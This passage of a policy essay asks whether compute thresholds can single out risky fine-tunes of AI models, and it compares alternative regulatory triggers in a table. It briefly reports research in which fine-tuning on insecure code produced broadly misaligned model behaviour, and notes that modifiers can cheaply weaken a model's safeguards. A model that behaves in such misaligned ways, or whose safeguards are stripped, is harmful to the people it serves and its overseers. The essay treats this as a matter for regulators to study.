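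The percentages depend heavily on the questions asked, as the gap between 20 and 6 per cent shows. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect was broad but varied from question to question. A single rate doesn't show what kind of misbehaviour occurred or how much of it the base model already produced. The experiments also used deliberately harmful training data, so they give no reason to expect trouble from a fine-tune on ordinary clinical notes.

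*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) concludes from earlier research that people who modify a model can weaken its safeguards at low cost.

### Is compute still a useful first filter?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", in a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes. She argued this partly because techniques such as step-by-step reasoning can change a model's risks without adding to its training compute.

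Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. They think it is a mistake to ask whether capability thresholds are better, because regulators can use both.

Heim and Koessler's defence works well for a threshold on new models, but it doesn't extend to modifications. A first filter can tolerate false alarms, since closer examination will clear them, but it has to catch most of the dangerous cases. In 2024 a model trained with little compute was very unlikely to be among the most capable, so a compute threshold missed few dangerous models. A modified model starts with everything the base model can do, so a filter based on the compute added will miss most of the changes that matter.

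Later developments have weakened the case for Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute. By Cursor's own figures, a regulator that followed it would now miss most of the compute used to train the Composer models. Distillation has also made it easier to build a capable model with little compute.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it compute for longer. When s1 was about to end an answer, Muennighoff and colleagues added the word "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its competition score from 50 to 57 per cent. The score stopped improving after about six such additions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could match one above it by computing for longer, but says that a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute.

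The compute threshold is also becoming less selective. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a threshold could make models worse if developers stop training just below it and leave flaws that further training would have fixed. Safety training counts towards a modifier's total, but it is usually such a small part that only a modifier already close to the threshold would be tempted to skip it.

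### What a lower threshold would catch

A regulator would need a threshold of about 4 × 10^18 FLOP to cover s1. Renting chips for that much computation costs less than $10. The same threshold would cover the adapter for writing up medical conversations, the Estonian model, and almost certainly the one for Ugandan languages. It still wouldn't cover an adapter trained on a million tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes less than a hundredth as much compute and could be enough to change the model's behavior.

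Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on the platform Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If one in a hundred needed a review, the Commission's model-evaluation unit, which had 36 staff when enforcement began, would have about 250 cases per person. Nearly all of the models reviewed would be harmless. The people modifying models would include students and small firms, and some would give up or ignore the law.

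A low threshold would therefore require a lot of work to find a few risky modifications, and the regulator could not use compute to identify them.

### Other ways to pick out risky modifications

Williams and colleagues want a trigger to track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and exclude most harmless projects. Compute is easy to measure, but it tracks risk poorly for small fine-tunes. Each alternative has a different weakness.

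**Capability tests** measure something much closer to what regulators care about. A company that modifies a model might have to act if the new version performed much better than the base model on tasks used in dangerous fields. But the result comes only after training, so the company can't plan around it. It also depends on how hard the tester tries, since a model that fails on its first attempt may succeed if given 64. Capability tests also would not detect emergent misalignment, which needs a separate test of behavior.

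**Triggers based on data or purpose** apply before training starts. For example, a law could cover anyone who fine-tunes a model on data about chemical or biological weapons. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such data is hard to separate from ordinary chemistry and biology. In the insecure-code experiments, the same code made a model misbehave or left it mostly unaffected depending on how the researchers presented it, so an inspector who looked only at the subject of the data would treat both cases alike.

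**Duties on the original provider** keep the number of regulated companies small. A provider could fine-tune its own model before release to see what a modifier might achieve, and leave a safety margin for improvements it hasn't thought of. If customers fine-tune through an API, the provider can also check who they are, inspect their data and withdraw access. It loses these controls once anyone can download the parameters. Strict duties might also lead providers to forbid all modification, which would block many useful projects.

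Designation by the Commission doesn't depend on compute, but it is best suited to rare, well-known cases because the Commission has to notice the model first, probably after its release. Designation alone also wouldn't settle whether the modifier or the original developer is the provider.

**Rules on use** don't require measuring the modification. Colorado's 2024 AI law covers systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans and health care. The EU's rules for high-risk systems are similar. Such rules suit hospitals and employers, but they do little to stop someone who fine-tunes a model to break into computers, because that person is already breaking the law and won't file the required paperwork.

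The table applies each approach to three examples.

| Approach | s1, trained on 1,000 maths problems | A fine-tune on insecure code | Composer 2.5 | When the modifier would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the base's compute | Not caught | Not caught | Very likely caught | Before training |
| Fixed threshold of 4 × 10^18 FLOP | Caught | Depends on the size of the model and dataset | Caught | Before training |
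| Capability test | Caught only if maths counts | Caught only if the test covers conduct | Probably caught | After training |
| Type of data | Not caught | Caught only if the law lists such code | Depends on whether the law lists software | Before training |
| Duties on the original provider | The provider could foresee part of the gain | Only if the provider tests for it | The provider could hardly foresee it | No duty on the modifier |
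| Designation | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Usually after release |
| Rules on use | Only in a regulated use | Only in a regulated use | Only in a regulated use | When choosing the use |

Williams and colleagues describe how aviation also regulates modifications. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft has to show that the whole aircraft remains safe, though minor changes face lighter requirements. Aviation regulators can usually identify a minor change by its effect on things like weight, balance and structural strength. Nobody has an equally reliable way to identify a minor fine-tune before testing the resulting model.

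Williams and colleagues therefore suggest that a modifier should have duties only if the base model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe the new version could be unacceptably dangerous. Those reasons would include heavy use of compute, a warning from the original provider, or a marked improvement on high-risk tasks. They suggest initially setting the compute threshold for modifiers at 10 per cent of the threshold for regulating the base model. If the EU's base-model threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the modifier threshold would be 10^24, about a third of the current fallback for systemic-risk models.

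This fits the evidence better than the one-third criterion alone, because it can cover a small fine-tune that someone deliberately made dangerous without also covering s1 and the Estonian model. It would probably miss a modifier who caused emergent misalignment by accident and had no reason to suspect it. It would also miss dangerous modifications of base models that are too small to be regulated.

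Williams and colleagues would not introduce these duties yet. In March 2025, they found few verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and requiring original providers to account for later modification in their risk assessments. Regulators would add duties for modifiers only if harm continued despite those measures. This approach is reasonable for most models, but it works only if the first serious incident is small enough to learn from.
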